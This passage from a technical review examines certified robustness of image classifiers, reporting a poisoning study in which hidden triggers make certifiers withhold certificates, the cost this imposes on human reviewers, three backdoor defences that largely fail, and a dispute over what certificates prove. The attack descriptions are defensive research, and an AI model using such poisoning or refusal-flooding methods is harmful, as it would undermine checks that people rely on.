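| MNIST, 0.02 | 1% added data | adversarial | 92.3% | 15.7% |
| MNIST, 0.05 | 1% added data | certified | 94.8% | 93.6% |
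| GTSRB, 0.005 | 1% added data | certified | 83.0% | 40.8% |
| GTSRB, 0.01 | 1% added data | certified | 73.4% | 32.2% |

The largest drop in certification was 95 percentage points. Lorenz and colleagues attribute it to 1% poisoned data in their abstract, but in the experiment the attacker controlled all of training. When the attacker could only add data, the largest drop was about 85 points, in a separate test with ordinary training on MNIST. These networks were small, but certification also fell for a larger traffic-sign network, from 20% to 10% at radius 0.005.

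In the 95-point case, the network still labelled 98.6% of the triggered images correctly. The certifier's bounds can be too loose, so we can't tell how many of the missing certificates were for false claims and how many were for true claims it failed to prove.

After certified training at a large radius, 93.6% of the triggered MNIST images still got a certificate, but many of these certificates must have been for wrong labels, because the networks' accuracy on triggered images averaged only 8.8% over the five radii tested. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that this kind of training pushes the network to choose some label with a large margin even when the training labels are random.

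The harm from refusals depends on the fallback. Lorenz and colleagues describe an app store that scans submissions for malware and sends uncertified ones to human reviewers. Suppose it receives 10,000 submissions a day and each review takes ten seconds. If 5% are uncertified, reviewing them takes about 1.4 hours a day. If an attacker raises the share to 95%, it takes more than 26 hours. The store must then hire more people, delay releases or accept submissions without a reliable check. In a self-driving car, the fallback may be the driver, who has to take over whenever a sign carries a sticker that causes a refusal.

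Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing defences against hidden triggers. Two failed to detect the attack because they look for a trigger that pushes inputs towards one class. The third, which removes rarely active neurons, raised the certified share of triggered images from 15.6% to at most 38.0%, compared with 90.8% for ordinary images. The researchers recommend designing a fallback that can handle the system's full load and proving limits on how often an attacker can force a refusal. The condition on r + d gives such a limit for attackers who change only the input, but not for those who have altered the network.

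### The dispute over what a certificate proves

Cullen and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure. One problem, which they call "detection without distinction" and formalise in a theorem, is that altered inputs can get certificates just as clean ones can.

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) had proved a result that seems to contradict this. (The ℓp distances include Euclidean length and the largest change to any coordinate.) By their Theorem 5.4, if a system returns a label only after certifying it with radius ε, and the attacker can move an input by at most ε, then no input that gets a label is an adversarial example, because the original input lies inside the certified ball.

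The two theorems make different assumptions about the attacker. Mangal and colleagues limit the attacker to changes no larger than the certified radius, and Cullen and colleagues accept that such an attacker is a special case. The two groups also define an attack differently. For Mangal and colleagues, an altered input is adversarial only if its label differs from that of the original. The table separates the questions a user might ask about a certified input.

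| Question | Attacker can't exceed the certified radius | Attacker can exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| Has someone altered the input? | unknown | unknown |
| Does it have the same label as the original? | yes | unknown |
| Is the label correct? | only if the original's label was | unknown |

Cullen and colleagues are therefore right that a certificate never proves that an input is untouched. But their example of a classifier that gives every input the same label doesn't contradict Theorem 5.4, because no alteration can change that classifier's label. For attackers within the limit, Theorem 5.4 gives users proof that any tampering had no effect on the label, which may matter more than detecting the tampering.

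Mangal and colleagues also prove that, in testing before deployment, the share of inputs that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies with radius ε is a lower bound on its accuracy under any attack of size up to ε. This assumes that changes of that size don't alter the correct label. For example, the globally robust CIFAR-10 network described earlier has a certified accuracy of 58.4% at radius 36/255, so no attack within that radius can push its test accuracy below 58.4%.

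In their view, this is how certification ends the "cat-and-mouse game" in which researchers keep proposing defences and others keep breaking them with stronger attacks. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) makes the same case, noting that adversarial training can be tested only with known attacks. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) adds that a single counterexample within the radius refutes a certificate, whereas a defence with a measured success rate of 60% already allows for individual failures.

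The guarantee's usefulness depends on how large a change it covers, and present limits are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Changing each of them by one step out of 255 would be practically invisible, but the change has length 0.22, which exceeds the limit of 36/255, or about 0.14. A real attacker has no reason to stay within such limits, and the attacks by Ghiasi and colleagues and by Vo and colleagues succeed by exceeding them.

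Mangal and colleagues acknowledge this objection but reply that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. They doubt that anyone can write a general definition of "looks the same to a person" that a verifier could use. If a second neural network judged the similarity, an attacker could fool both networks at once. They add that robustness to some larger changes can still be certified. A rotated image may be far from the original in pixel values, but a single angle describes the rotation, so a verifier can check a range of angles.

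A certificate can also assume a limit on where the attacker makes changes instead of on how large they are. *MRCert* (2026) aims to certify images that may already contain a patch, a small area that an attacker may have altered in any way, when they reach the system. On ImageNet, it certified more such images than an earlier method, by 8.2 percentage points for patches of 16 pixels and 3.5 points for patches of 32. However, *MRCert* warns that an altered image can get a certificate for a wrong label if the classifier was already wrong about the original, which is the case in the last row of the table.

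*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives up the guarantee for individual inputs by replacing the full verifier, at the time of use, with a check that needs less computation. It calibrates this check with certificates from the full verifier so that the average rate of false approvals stays below a chosen limit. That may be acceptable when inputs arise naturally, but against an adversary it has the same weakness as the argument that borderline inputs are rare. If the check wrongly approves 1% of ordinary inputs, an attacker who can find that 1% may submit only those inputs.
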